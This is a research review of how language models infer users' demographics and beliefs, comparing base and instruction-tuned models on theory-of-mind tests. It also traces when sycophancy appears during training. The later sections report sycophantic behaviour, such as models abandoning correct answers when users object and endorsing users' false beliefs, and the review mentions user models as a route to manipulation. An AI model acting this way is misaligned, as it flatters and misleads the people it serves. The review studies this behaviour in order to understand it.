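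### Real conversations

Real users do not write to reveal their age or education. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) trained probes on two collections of real conversations whose participants had reported their own demographics. PRISM has 8,011 conversations that 1,500 people from 75 countries held with 21 language models. The Community Alignment dataset has 26,521 English conversations with people in India and the United States. The researchers probed every layer of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, and never put the same participant in both the training and the test data.

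In some of the later layers, the probes usually did better than random guessing and better than always choosing the most common group, but their scores were low. The highest macro F1 was around 40 out of 100 for distinguishing all the groups in the data, and around 70 for distinguishing two groups of equal size, where guessing would score about 50.

Asking a much larger model gave little improvement. Kimi K2.6 read the PRISM conversations and had to choose a value for each of seven attributes. It did better than always giving the most common answer on only two, gender (59% against 50%) and English proficiency (70% against 59%). On education it was right 33% of the time, the same as random guessing among three levels. GPT-3.5 had reached 79% on education, although with different categories and from dating profiles, which people write to describe themselves. A request for a recipe may contain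 almost no information about the user.

Probes can also fail on real conversations because they were trained on the wrong kind of evidence. Holmov and colleagues trained probes on prompts that opened with an explicit statement about the user, followed by an unrelated task. Macro F1 was 98 or 99 on such prompts, but fell to between 39 and 43 on natural conversations, where the target was the model's own multiple-choice answer about the user. Probes trained on natural conversations reached 70 to 72 on the same test. The hidden states therefore contained much of the information, but the probes trained on explicit statements had learned the wrong direction for extracting it.

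Neplenbroek and colleagues also tested whether demographics affected the advice that models gave. They added questions about salaries, benefits, medicine, law and politics to the end of each conversation. Where recommended salaries differed significantly between demographic groups, the largest gap between groups averaged about $360 and never exceeded $571. Recommendations could differ by as much as $20,000 between individual conversations. The topic of the conversation was generally the best predictor of the advice. Salary recommendations were higher after conversations about luxury travel and lower after conversations about budgets or looking for a job.

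Neplenbroek and colleagues conclude that inference about demographics is probably not the main cause of the differences in advice. That seems right for the attributes they measured, such as age, gender and education, but they did not measure income. A model might well infer from a conversation about luxury hotels that the user is rich, and recommend a higher salary for that reason. The inference would often be wrong, because participants started three-quarters of the Community Alignment conversations from a prompt the researchers supplied, but it would still be part of the user model. The model might equally be repeating the tone of the earlier conversation without inferring anything about the user, and the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

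### Revealed beliefs and a decoder that reads them

If the user model can be wrong, a probe trained on users' true attributes has the wrong target, because it learns to predict those attributes even where the user model differs from them. Choi and colleagues, at the research organisation Transluce, instead use "revealed beliefs", meaning what a model takes to be true of the user, judged from how it answers follow-up questions.

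To measure a model's belief about a user's nationality, for example, the researchers continue the conversation with "Where can I renew my driver's license?" If the model gives the address of an office in Tokyo, it has treated the user as someone living in Japan. The researchers sample several answers and use GPT-4.1-mini to label which nationality, if any, each answer assumes. The average of those labels is the revealed belief.

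This gave them labels for training a decoder, a second network that answers questions in plain English about the first network's activations. The training took four steps:

1. The researchers generated system prompts (background instructions that the user does not see) that revealed one of 80 user attributes, such as how often the user exercises. They paired each with a question whose answer should depend on that attribute, such as how many calories to eat per day.
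2. They kept only the pairs where the model's answer revealed the intended belief, and revealed it more strongly than the same question did without the background. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, about 79,000 of 399,000 pairs survived.
3. They saved the activations from the user's question, leaving out those from the system prompt. The question about calories does not mention exercise, so the decoder had to find what the model had carried forward from the background.
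4. They took a copy of the same Llama model, inserted the saved activations in place of some dummy tokens, and trained the copy to answer questions such as what the model believed about the user's exercise habits.

A decoder with billions of parameters could easily learn to guess well without relying on anything the first model uses, so Choi and colleagues tested it in two ways. The consistency test checks whether the decoder's answer matches the first model's revealed belief. The control test changes the activations until the decoder gives a different answer, such as "male" instead of "female", and checks whether the first model's behaviour changes to match.

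For real conversations, the researchers used PRISM, but revealed beliefs were hard to obtain there because many follow-up questions led to much the same answer whatever the conversation had been about. Stories about the user, for example, almost always had a woman as the main character. Only two requests worked, for an imaginary Wikipedia infobox about the user and an imaginary obituary, and they worked only for gender and only with the 8B model. The researchers kept the conversations where both requests gave the same gender.

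In these conversations, the decoder identified users' actual gender 61% of the time, against 56% for asking the model directly. Always giving the more common gender would be right about half the time across PRISM, so neither method revealed much about the users. The decoder agreed with the model's revealed belief more often, 73% of the time, which was also better than a linear probe trained on users' actual gender. This is what one would expect if the decoder was reading the model's impression of the user, including its mistakes. The strength of this evidence depends on how evenly the revealed beliefs were divided, because a decoder can easily agree with a model that nearly always assumes the same gender.

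In the larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the decoder identified users' gender 47% of the time, against 26% when the model was asked an open question and 6% when it was asked a multiple-choice question. Choi and colleagues suggest that asking a model directly may become less reliable as models become more capable. The 6% score is so far below chance that the model was probably avoiding the answers "male" and "female". Direct questions can therefore fail badly, but the decoder's 47% is no better than always naming the more common gender.

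The control test used simpler text from invented users, whose descriptions of themselves hinted at their gender, country, religion or occupation. A decoder that read a single middle layer was about as accurate as one that read every layer. But when the researchers altered the middle-layer activations until that decoder's output switched to a new attribute, the first model's behaviour changed much less than the output did. When they used the decoder that read every layer, the behaviour usually changed too. For gender, they measured success by how the model completed an infobox they had started, which is a narrower test than ordinary advice.

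Choi and colleagues also altered the model without using the decoder. They first traced which individual neurons, the network's smallest computing units, led the model to name a user's country in the infobox. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) describes the same kind of tracing for gender, country, occupation and religion, and calls the infobox task "relatively contrived". Choi and colleagues found 14 influential neurons for France, 26 for India and 8 for South Korea. When a user had mentioned kimchi stew, turning up the French neurons made the model more likely to name France as the user's country. The decoder's answer also moved towards France, although the decoder had never been trained on such changes. This is good evidence that the decoder and the neurons are connected to the same underlying state, at least for attributes as simple as a country.

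### When reading and steering come apart

Holmov and colleagues developed a method that trains for reading and steering together. It compresses the hidden state at the end of a conversation into 128 numbers and adds them to a second copy of the model that has not been given the conversation. Training adjusts the compression until the second copy gives the same multiple-choice answers about the user as a model given the full conversation. Since the second copy has no other information about the conversation, the 128 numbers must contain whatever it needs to answer.

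A probe could read the user's attributes from the compressed state's 128 numbers almost as well as from the full hidden state, but the compressed state was much better for steering. In Llama-3.1-8B, pushing the compressed state towards a new attribute value changed 78% of the model's answers about that attribute, while a push of the same size based on the full hidden state changed 21%, and a random push changed 13%. The advantage was smaller in Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B. So a direction that separates users well does not necessarily affect the model's answers, and a steering experiment may fail only because the researchers pushed in the wrong direction.

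Holmov and colleagues measured the 78% with the kind of multiple-choice question they had used in training. For free writing, they offer only examples of changes, such as a story whose main character changes gender. The steering was also imprecise, since changing one attribute altered an average of 37% of the answers about the other twelve. Some spillover is reasonable, because a model told that a user is a child should also change its view of their education, but spillover makes it harder to attribute a change in advice to any one belief. Finally, the method defines belief by multiple-choice answers, which looks risky given how Llama-3.1-70B responded to such questions about gender.

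The experiments are good evidence that instruction-tuned chatbots can carry information about a user in a form that affects how they answer. The evidence is strongest when the user has said something revealing, and for familiar attributes such as gender and country. It is much weaker for the faint cues in ordinary requests. Almost none of this work concerns the states that would matter most for manipulation, such as loneliness or a willingness to be flattered.

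None of these methods alone compares a tuned model with its base model, so none can show whether tuning created the user model, strengthened it or left it unchanged. They could be adapted to do so. Garg's objection would then be weaker, because both checkpoints would process the same wording and any difference between their probe scores would have to come from the networks. But the conversations would need to leave room for the scores to differ. On the TalkTuner conversations, where the floors are 92% to 98%, a base model and its tuned version could represent users quite differently and still get almost identical scores.

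## Base models and instruction-tuned models compared

No published study appears to have trained the same probes for user attributes, such as age or education, on both a base model and the assistant built from it. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), which introduced TalkTuner, probed only a chat model. The closest evidence comes from experiments on related skills, such as tracking what a character in a story believes or predicting what users will type. On balance, this evidence suggests that instruction tuning mostly changes how readily a model expresses and uses its inferences about people. Tuning may also improve the inferences, but the evidence for that comes from experiments with story characters and is clearest in small models.

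### Beliefs inside the network

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want or intend, and to use this to predict their behaviour. The usual test is a story in which a character misses an important event. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker replaces the oat milk with almond milk. If Noor does not see the swap, she still believes the pitcher contains oat milk.

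In *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024) used stories like this to compare base and tuned models. They gave 12 models from the Pythia and Llama-2 families a story followed by a statement about the milk, and saved the hidden state at the last token. They trained one linear probe to predict from this state whether the statement was true, and another to predict whether it was true from Noor's point of view. The probes did better on larger models and on tuned ones, and tuning made the most difference in small models. The tuned Pythia model was tuned only with supervised training, while the Llama-2 chat models also went through RLHF.

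This is the best evidence that tuning strengthens inference, because both versions of a model read the same story and neither had to answer a question. When the researchers shuffled the labels, the probes' accuracy fell to chance, so the probes were not simply powerful enough to fit anything. But small changes to the prompt that kept its meaning could lower their accuracy, so the size of the advantage may depend on the wording. Tuning might also have only rearranged information the base model already had. And the story includes an explicit statement of what Noor saw, whereas a user who asks for a recipe rarely mentions their education.

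A model can also represent a character's belief internally and still answer questions about it wrongly. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) probed the attention heads of Mistral-7B-Instruct, the components that move information from one part of a text to another. A probe could read the main character's belief from some heads with over 80% accuracy. Yet the model answered only 33% of questions about false beliefs correctly, when guessing between the two options would give 50%. Shifting the heads' activations in a direction found by the probes raised this to 66%, but lowered accuracy on true beliefs from 95% to 85%. Shifting them in a random direction changed almost nothing. A base model that fails such a question may likewise represent the right answer internally, so its failure is weak evidence that it has not made the inference.

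### Answers to theory-of-mind tests

Most comparisons of base and tuned models measure only what the models state in their answers. The largest gap appears in an early comparison, *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2023), which tested 11 models and 73 children aged 7 to 10. In one test, they had to say where Sally would look for a ball that Anne had moved while Sally was away. Others involved white lies and sarcasm, or required keeping track of what one character thought another believed. No base model matched the children's average across the tests, while the largest and most heavily tuned models beat it, with GPT-4 well ahead. The researchers suggested that tuning works like the social rewards children get for cooperative communication, and may improve a model's ability to take the other person's perspective.

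The details support a weaker conclusion. Three of the four base models beat the children on the simple version of the Sally test. The children's average there was easy to beat, at only 0.45 out of 1, partly because they had to type and explain their answers. On the longest test, the base models also scored below the children on memory questions, which asked only for facts from the story. The base models therefore seem to have struggled with long prompts or the answer format more than with reasoning about other minds.

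The 2023 comparison also did not separate the effects of tuning from other differences between models. It had no base version of GPT-4, and few of its tuned models were paired with a base version. The study did include both versions of Falcon-7B, and the tuned one failed every question about what one character thinks another believes.

Two studies from 2026 compared base and tuned models more fairly. Both used the same 192 short passages, each ending in an unfinished sentence such as "John thinks the book is in the". For each passage, they compared the probabilities the model gave to two possible next words instead of asking it for an answer. In this example, the words named the place where John left the book and the place where someone else moved it.

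$$\text{log odds}=\log p(\text{old place})-\log p(\text{new place})$$

A positive value means that the model predicts John will think the object is still in its old place, which is correct only if he missed the move. A base model can do this task as naturally as a tuned one, because the task only requires continuing a text.

*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 open models in this way. A tenfold increase in size was associated with about eight more percentage points of accuracy, but instruction tuning made no significant difference. The best score was 74.5%, against 83% for humans, and both the base and tuned versions of OLMo 2 13B were among the top performers. These results don't rule out a small benefit from tuning. Average accuracy was only 56%, where guessing would give 50%, so many models had little ability for tuning to improve.

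*Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) did find a benefit from instruction tuning, which raised the log odds of a correct answer by 0.33 across 17 models (plausible range 0.07 to 0.57). That increase would take a model from 50% to 58% correct. Training for reasoning raised the log odds by 0.74, which would take the same model to 68%. The two studies may disagree because Trott and colleagues compared one average score per model, while Kouwenhoven and colleagues analysed individual answers and let the effect of tuning vary with the kind of question.

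The table gives the accuracy of OLMo 2 7B at the end of pretraining, before any tuning. Accuracy varied a good deal. The word "thinks" makes models more likely to answer with the book's old location, whether or not John saw the book move, perhaps because people mostly write "John thinks" when John may be wrong.

| Unfinished sentence | John missed the move | John saw the move |
|---|---|---|
| "John thinks the book is in the" | 56% | 69% |
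| "John goes to get the book from the" | 4% | 100% |

Instruction tuning partly corrected the models' failure on false beliefs when the sentence lacked "thinks". Training for reasoning made that failure worse and lowered accuracy on true beliefs. It raised the overall score but made the models depend more on that one verb. When the researchers followed OLMo 2 through its training stages, instruction tuning and DPO helped the smaller models with false beliefs. Post-training did little to help most of the models with true beliefs, and it made the largest one clearly worse at them.

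Tuning brings at most a small and uneven improvement when the prompts are identical. Much of the large gap in 2023 probably came from the choice of models and prompts.

### Reinforcement learning on theory of mind

Developers could also train for theory of mind directly, since a program can check the answers to questions about Sally. Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, did this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was already instruction-tuned. They gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and another 0.1 for following the required format. They trained seven versions on different mixtures of three datasets.

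Scores on the training datasets rose sharply, in one case from 27% to over 90%. On OpenToM, which was not used for training, the seven trained versions scored between 56.9% and 61.8%, compared with 59.2% for the untrained model when it reasoned step by step.

The results on nested beliefs suggest why the gains didn't transfer. A first-order question is about what Anne believes, a second-order question is about what Ben thinks Anne believes, and so on. One version was trained on questions of the first three orders.

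| Order of the question | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| First | 65.8% | 73.3% |
| Second | 48.3% | 77.5% |
| Third | 29.2% | 86.7% |
| Fourth (not in the training data) | 34.2% | 94.2% |

The model did best on fourth-order questions, which should have been the hardest if it was following the chain of beliefs. It had probably learned a regularity in the templates that generated the stories.

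*From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) reports a better outcome from training on a cleaner dataset, after finding shortcuts in several popular theory-of-mind datasets. Reinforcement learning with written reasoning beat both supervised training and reinforcement learning without reasoning, including on other datasets and on stories with altered facts. The two findings are compatible if reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns the reward most easily. Post-training can therefore improve theory of mind, but ordinary post-training may not, because rewarding correct mathematics or agreeable answers does much less to train a model to track what someone else believes.

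### Predicting what users write

Another approach is to compare how well the two versions of a model predict what people write. Since inferring the author helps a model predict text, a model that predicts less well might have lost information about authors. Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting vs. Acting*, found that models trained with RLHF get worse at predicting arbitrary documents. They suggest that these models build long answers around certain phrases, which recur across answers to the same prompt. Concentrating probability on those phrases keeps an answer coherent but leaves less probability for everything else people might write.

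Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, studied the prediction of users directly. They trained models to write the user's side of a conversation, using about 344,000 real conversations with ChatGPT. They measured performance by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token:

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i\mid x_{<i})\right)$$

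A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The table gives perplexity on users' messages in PRISM, which was not in the training data. The model also received a short summary of what the user wanted.

| Llama model | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 53.5 | 40.9 |
| Instruction-tuned | 20.8 | 36.3 |
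| Base, then trained to write as a user | 10.3 | 7.4 |

Naous and colleagues found that base models were the better starting point for this training. The 8-billion-parameter simulator that started from the tuned model had a perplexity of 27.3, while the one that started from the base model had 7.4 with the summary and 14.9 without it. Before the extra training, however, the base models predicted users worse than the tuned ones, probably because the tuned models had already been trained on the chat format.

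Tuned models were also bad at playing users when prompted to. In one test, the simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replied that it wasn't sure and asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, tried to answer its own question about 61% of the time. A detector of AI-written text gave messages from such simulators an average probability of at most 3% of being human-written, compared with 90% for messages from real users.

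Tuning clearly changes a model's writing habits, but these results are poor evidence that it weakens user models. An assistant may infer that a user is a teenager without being able to type like one. The simulators also imitated users in general, so their scores mostly reflect how well they reproduced typos, short messages and vague requests.

Base models are reportedly unusually good at recognising authors. GPT-4's base model, for example, is reported to have identified Gwern. These reports fit the finding that RLHF weakens prediction. But post-training evidently doesn't remove the ability, since Claude Fable 5.2, a released assistant, named the right reviewer for more than half of the anonymous conference reviews in Desai and colleagues' study. Post-training might still reduce the ability, but testing this would require comparing the assistant with its base model, which Anthropic has not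 released.

### Using what the user has said

The clearest evidence that tuning changes how a model uses information about the user is in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), which compares attention heads in the base and tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Heads in the later layers, which retrieve the answer to a question, had almost the same effect in both versions. Heads in the earlier layers carry an opinion the user has stated. The ten strongest of these in the tuned model had an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model.

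The doubling probably overstates the change, because the researchers picked those ten heads for being strong in the tuned model. Across all the early heads, the effect in the tuned model rose by 1.33 for each unit of effect in the base model, compared with 1.01 for the late heads. Tuning therefore seems to have amplified a mechanism that had already formed in pretraining. The user states the opinion outright, so the model doesn't have to infer anything, and tuning changed only how the model uses the opinion.

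Demographics give a different result. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (2026) describes an experiment in which models answered survey questions as people with stated demographics. To measure how far two groups' answers differed, the researchers used total variation distance:

$$TV(p,q)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k-q_k|$$

Here $p_k$ and $q_k$ are the shares of each group that choose answer *k*. If 60% of one group and 45% of another answer yes to a yes-or-no question, the distance is 0.15. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the average distance between groups was 0.19 to 0.23, whereas real groups differed by 0.07 to 0.15. The base model was therefore already using demographics, and it exaggerated the differences between groups. With the same prompt, the base and tuned versions showed about the same amount of bias.

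Tuning may therefore have different effects on different kinds of information about a user. That would make sense if human judges tend to reward answers that respect their opinions, while developers train models not to stereotype people by race or gender. But one experiment measured the effect of individual heads and the other measured the distribution of survey answers, so the contrast is only suggestive.

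A third experiment, reported in *Training LLMs with Reinforcement Learning for Intent-Aware Personalized Question Answering* (Amirizaniani, Lee and colleagues, 2026), tested how well models help with personal problems. The researchers gave models questions such as "Should I quit my job?" along with the user's account of their situation. They used reinforcement learning to train the models to write down what the user really wanted before answering. Another language model scored the answers on whether they covered the points that mattered to that user. The table shows average scores out of 100 with an ordinary prompt and after the training.

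| Model | Base, before | Tuned, before | Base, after | Tuned, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.6 | 38.3 | 45.7 | 45.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 53.6 | 54.6 | 57.5 | 57.9 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 52.6 | 51.9 | 60.7 | 59.5 |

In an appendix, Amirizaniani and colleagues write that the tuned models finished about 2% ahead on average, but their main results show the base versions of Qwen and Mistral slightly ahead and the two Gemmas almost level. They also report that the tuned models earned more reward at the start and learned faster. Some of this early advantage may have come from following formatting instructions, because the models had to put their reasoning, the user's aim and the answer inside separate tags. The base models caught up within 200 training steps, which would be surprising if instruction tuning had given the tuned models an understanding of users that the base models lacked.

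### What else could explain the differences

The most obvious problem in these comparisons is the format of the prompt. GPT-3 did badly on the Sally test when van Duijn and colleagues asked it open questions, although an earlier study had found much better results. They think this is because the earlier study had GPT-3 complete a text instead. If one model's apparent theory of mind depends this much on the format, a comparison that gives base and tuned models different formats can't isolate the effect of tuning.

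The survey experiment has a good solution, which is to run three conditions:

1. the base model with a plain text to complete;
2. the tuned model with the same plain text;
3. the tuned model with its normal chat format.

The difference between the first two conditions comes from the weights, and that between the last two from the format. Plain text may still put a tuned model at a disadvantage. The researchers could use only 78% of the tuned Mistral-7B's outputs in the second condition, compared with 100% of the base model's.

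Tuned models may also refuse to guess, or leave out what they have inferred. In *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), OLMo and Gemma sometimes didn't mention a user's age even though their answers showed they had retained it. Scoring such answers as ignorance would make tuned models seem worse at inferring user traits than they are. A partial remedy is to read the probabilities of the possible answers instead of the model's written answer, as *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) does for 11 matched pairs of base and tuned models. It is only partial because training a model to refuse can also change those probabilities.

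In *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) tested how much safety training matters by suppressing the tendency to refuse in three tuned models. The models became much more willing to attribute minds to animals, robots and themselves, but their scores on three theory-of-mind tests didn't change significantly. Refusal is therefore unlikely to explain the results on stories. It could matter far more for user attributes, because a model has much more reason to refuse to guess a user's race than to refuse to say where Sally will look for her ball. Repeating the experiment with questions about the user would test this.

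The base Llama model exaggerated the differences between demographic groups. If training against stereotyping reduced that exaggeration, the model would use demographics less but answer more accurately. The same change would therefore count as a loss in a study that measured only how much the model used demographics, and as a gain in one that measured only accuracy.

Finally, tuning can improve general skills that a test of user modelling also requires. When *Reading Between the Prompts* tested for age, OLMo and Llama sometimes seemed to mistake a child for a teenager because they had miscalculated the child's birth year. Questions about plain facts from the same conversation can catch such problems. If tuning has improved user modelling, scores on the user-modelling test should rise more than scores on the factual questions.

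Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, raise the more basic objection that a model can give the same answers as people without reaching them in the same way. They compare this with a robot programmed to raise its arm whenever it sees a red dot, which would pass the mirror test for self-recognition. They also warn that developers of closed models may keep training on new test questions, which would raise scores without changing how the model works. The first point matters less for predicting how a chatbot will affect its users than it does in psychology, since a crude method that reliably detects loneliness could still do harm. The second is a good reason to use open models whose training data researchers can inspect.

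### An experiment that would settle the question

OLMo would be a good model to study because its developers publish the training data and checkpoints from each stage. Researchers would take the base model and the checkpoints after instruction tuning, DPO and RLVR. They should also include a checkpoint from earlier in pretraining, because a model released as "base" may already have changed in relevant ways. As *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning* (2025) explains, some developers end pretraining with a stage on a smaller, more specialised set of texts. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that this stage made no meaningful difference to OLMo 2's false-belief scores, but it might still affect what the model infers about users.

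The conversations should come from real people who have reported their own attributes, as in PRISM, and no person should appear in both the training and the test data. The researchers would give every checkpoint the same conversations, once as a plain transcript and once in the chat format. To set a floor, as Garg did, they would also train a text-only classifier on the users' own messages. On the TalkTuner conversations, Garg found that those messages alone gave the same floor as the full conversations, so the clues to users' attributes were in what the users wrote.

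To measure inferring, the researchers would train the same kind of probe separately on each checkpoint and compare its accuracy with the floor. The change due to one stage of training is then

$$\Delta_{\text{infer}}=A_{\text{after}}-A_{\text{before}}$$

where *A* is the probe's accuracy on people it has not seen. The floor cancels out of this difference, but it still shows whether either probe has found anything that the wording doesn't give away. A second, more powerful probe would help to detect rearranged information. If the linear probe improved after tuning and the powerful one did not, tuning would probably have made the information easier to read without adding to it.

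Small differences in accuracy between the two checkpoints would be hard to detect. PRISM has 1,500 participants, so an accuracy near 50% would have a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points even if every participant served once as a test case. Testing both checkpoints on the same people would reduce the uncertainty about the difference, but rare groups would remain a problem. Holmov and colleagues excluded three to six of their 44 categories, depending on the model, because they had too few examples. A comparison of checkpoints would need to use the same categories for both.

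The researchers would score stating by asking each checkpoint about the user and reading the probabilities of the possible answers. They would count refusals separately, so that declining to answer isn't scored the same as guessing wrongly. They would also ask about facts the user had mentioned, to check general ability.

To test whether a model uses its user model, researchers would end each conversation with the same request for advice and measure how much the answers differed between groups of users. Since the topic of the conversation can also affect the advice, they would need to steer the user model as well. Activations differ in size between models, so steering of a fixed strength might have a large effect at one checkpoint and a negligible one at the next. Holmov and colleagues dealt with this by scaling the steering strength to the average size of the activations, and the same adjustment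 would work between checkpoints.

Instruction tuning gives a model more training as well as a particular kind of training, and either could change its probe scores. To separate these effects, the researchers could train a copy of the base model on the same amount of ordinary text, with no chats in it, and run the same tests on it. If its probe scores improved as much as the instruction-tuned model's, learning to be an assistant would not be the cause of the improvement.

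## When sycophancy appears during training

Researchers usually blame sycophancy on preference optimisation, because human judges seem to favour responses that agree with the user. In 2026, several groups tested models at each stage of training, and most found plenty of sycophancy before preference optimisation. Preference optimisation can still increase sycophancy a great deal, depending on how the developers made the preference data and which kind of sycophancy the researchers measure.

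### How human preferences came to take the blame

*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) introduced the best-known test of sycophancy. An imaginary user describes their background and views, then asks the model to choose between two answers to a question about politics, philosophy or natural language processing research. A model that ignored the user's description would choose the answer that matched their views about half the time, but large models chose it more often.

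Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) note in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that the large models tested by Perez and co-authors already agreed with users before any RLHF, which neither strengthened nor removed the tendency. These results fit badly with Perez and co-authors' suspicion that flaws in human preferences were responsible. Wei and co-authors (2023) also found sycophancy in base versions of Google's PaLM, and instruction tuning made it stronger. OpenAI's base models showed little or no sycophancy on the language-processing questions.

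The main evidence that human preferences contribute to sycophancy comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). They tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all trained on human feedback. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it, and often repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. A user's tentative wrong guess lowered accuracy by up to 27%. When users replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

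Sharma and colleagues then looked for the cause in hh-rlhf, a collection of human preferences that Anthropic used in training. GPT-4 labelled 15,000 pairs of responses on 23 features, and a statistical model used the labels to predict which response the human judge had preferred. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors. But no single feature changed the probability by more than about six percentage points, and the judges also favoured truthful responses.

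They also tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a sycophantic response above a bare correction 95% of the time. This figure probably overstates its bias towards sycophancy, because the corrections gave no explanation and each sycophantic response was the best of 4,096 attempts. When the correction explained the user's error, the reward model usually scored it higher, although on the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic response higher 45% of the time.

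Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects. Two kinds of sycophancy, biased feedback and repeating the user's mistakes, increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. But when the researchers used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 responses from another model, repeated mistakes became less common. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so Sharma and colleagues concluded that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning had probably contributed. Many later papers attributed sycophancy to preference training more confidently than Sharma and colleagues did.

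Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when preference training should increase sycophancy. In an idealised version of RLHF, the trained model's probability of giving response *y* to prompt *x* is

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{start}}$ is the model before this stage, *r* is the reward, β measures how hard training pushes towards high rewards, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a model endorses a user's false belief 30% of the time, β is 1, and every endorsement scores one point more than every correction. Training then raises the rate to 54%. If corrections score one point more, the rate falls to 14%. If the starting rate is only 1%, the same advantage for endorsements raises it to less than 3%. Preference training can therefore amplify sycophancy, but the starting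 model has to supply some.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly human judges reward agreement in three datasets, using a language model to grade how far each response agreed with the user. In hh-rlhf, judges preferred the more agreeable response in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a margin of 10.6 points. The margin was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where people vote on responses to their own messages, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which recruited judges in five countries. Ties were the most common result in all three datasets.

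Much of this preference is harmless, because the user is often right. It is troubling when the user is wrong, and the datasets differ sharply in those cases. On mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, the margin in favour of agreement was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in hh-rlhf and −2.3 in Community Alignment. People may be more forgiving of flattery when judging their own conversations. These results weaken the claim that human judges generally reward flattery, but even a small preference can have a large effect if training optimises for it strongly enough.

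### Three benchmarks, three answers

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested checkpoints from three open model families on three benchmarks to find out when sycophancy appears. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question after the user objects. The Perez benchmark uses the opinion questions described above. ELEPHANT measures "social" sycophancy in advice, such as comforting the user, avoiding direct guidance or accepting a doubtful premise. The table gives each score as a percentage.

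| Benchmark | Model | Base | SFT | After preference optimisation | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Perez | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Perez | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Perez | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
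| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In every row, the SFT checkpoint's score is at least 92% of the model's score after preference optimisation. Preference optimisation raises the score in only four of the nine rows, by an average of 4.2 points.

The 92% figure overstates the case. A model that ignored the user would score about 50% on the Perez benchmark, so even the base models have 78% to 88% of the later score. The share of the increase since the base model that had happened by the end of SFT is more informative. On this benchmark, SFT accounted for all of the increase for SmolLM3, about 78% for OLMo 3 and 64% for Tülu 3. Most of the increase still came before preference optimisation, but DPO contributed about a third of it for Tülu 3.

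OLMo 3's largest increase on the Perez benchmark, 11.7 points, came during RLVR, which is surprising because that stage does not directly reward agreement.

The three benchmarks also gave conflicting results for SFT. Between the base model and the SFT checkpoint, scores in every family fell on SycEval but rose on Perez and ELEPHANT. Part of the rise on ELEPHANT may come from learning to respond like an assistant. A base model completing a question-and-answer text is unlikely to comfort anyone, and scores for comforting the user and avoiding direct guidance jumped at SFT. Scores for accepting the user's premise were already high in the base models and changed much less.

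The fall on SycEval also hides some variation. SmolLM3 scored only 24.5% after an extra stage of training between its base and SFT checkpoints. SFT then made the model more sycophantic, raising its score to 53.4%.

Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They found a direction in each final model's activations that separated agreeing from disagreeing answers to the Perez questions, then measured how strongly each dataset activated it. Examples from SFT and preference data scored about the same on average, but SFT used 7 to 43 times as many examples. The four highest-scoring datasets in every family were also SFT datasets.

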